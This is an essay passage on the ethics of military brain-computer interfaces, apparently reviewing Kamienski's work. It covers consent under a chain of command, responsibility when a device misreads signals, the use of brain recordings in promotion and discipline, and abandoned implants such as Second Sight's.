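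Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* discusses devices that read brain signals and stimulate the brain in response. They can work without the wearer noticing, so a soldier might agree to wear one without understanding how it was influencing him at a given moment. Some patients with electrodes implanted for deep-brain stimulation have said they felt like an "electric doll". If a soldier's device misread his signals and contributed to a wrongful killing, it would be unclear whether he, his commander or the manufacturer should be held responsible.

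The military projects Kamienski mentions are more modest. The US Air Force has worked with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention, and another company, Aptima, is developing a helmet system to monitor helicopter pilots' mental state. These devices monitor the brain without stimulating it, but they raise questions of consent.

A soldier can hardly refuse freely if the officer asking for volunteers also writes her next evaluation. A doctor outside her chain of command could ask instead and keep her answer confidential, and the army could guarantee an equivalent post to anyone who declined. Regulators may also offer some protection. In 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from vaccinating soldiers against anthrax without their consent, because the Food and Drug Administration had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax. But such a ruling protects soldiers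 only until the regulator approves the product.

Brain recordings could also reveal fear, exhaustion or illness, which a commander might use in deciding whom to promote. The DARPA system for lookouts sometimes detected a lookout's brain responding to a threat he had not consciously noticed. If such a threat later killed someone, the recording could make it seem that he had seen it and done nothing. It would be unfair to punish him for failing to act on a threat he was unaware of, so an army that keeps these recordings should bar their use in discipline and promotion.

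A soldier can easily take off a headset, but if her squad's software relies on signals from all nine members, withdrawing makes the others less safe, and they will press her to keep it on. To make withdrawal practical, squads would have to train with some members disconnected, which they should do anyway because signals can be jammed. Deleting her recordings after she withdraws may not remove what a model has already learned from them.

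A soldier who wants to stop using an implant needs surgery to remove it, and otherwise depends on a company to keep maintaining it. More than 350 people received retinal implants from Second Sight, an American company that stopped supporting them around 2020 when it had financial trouble. An army that offers implants should therefore guarantee in writing to maintain or remove them after the soldier leaves, even if the manufacturer closes.
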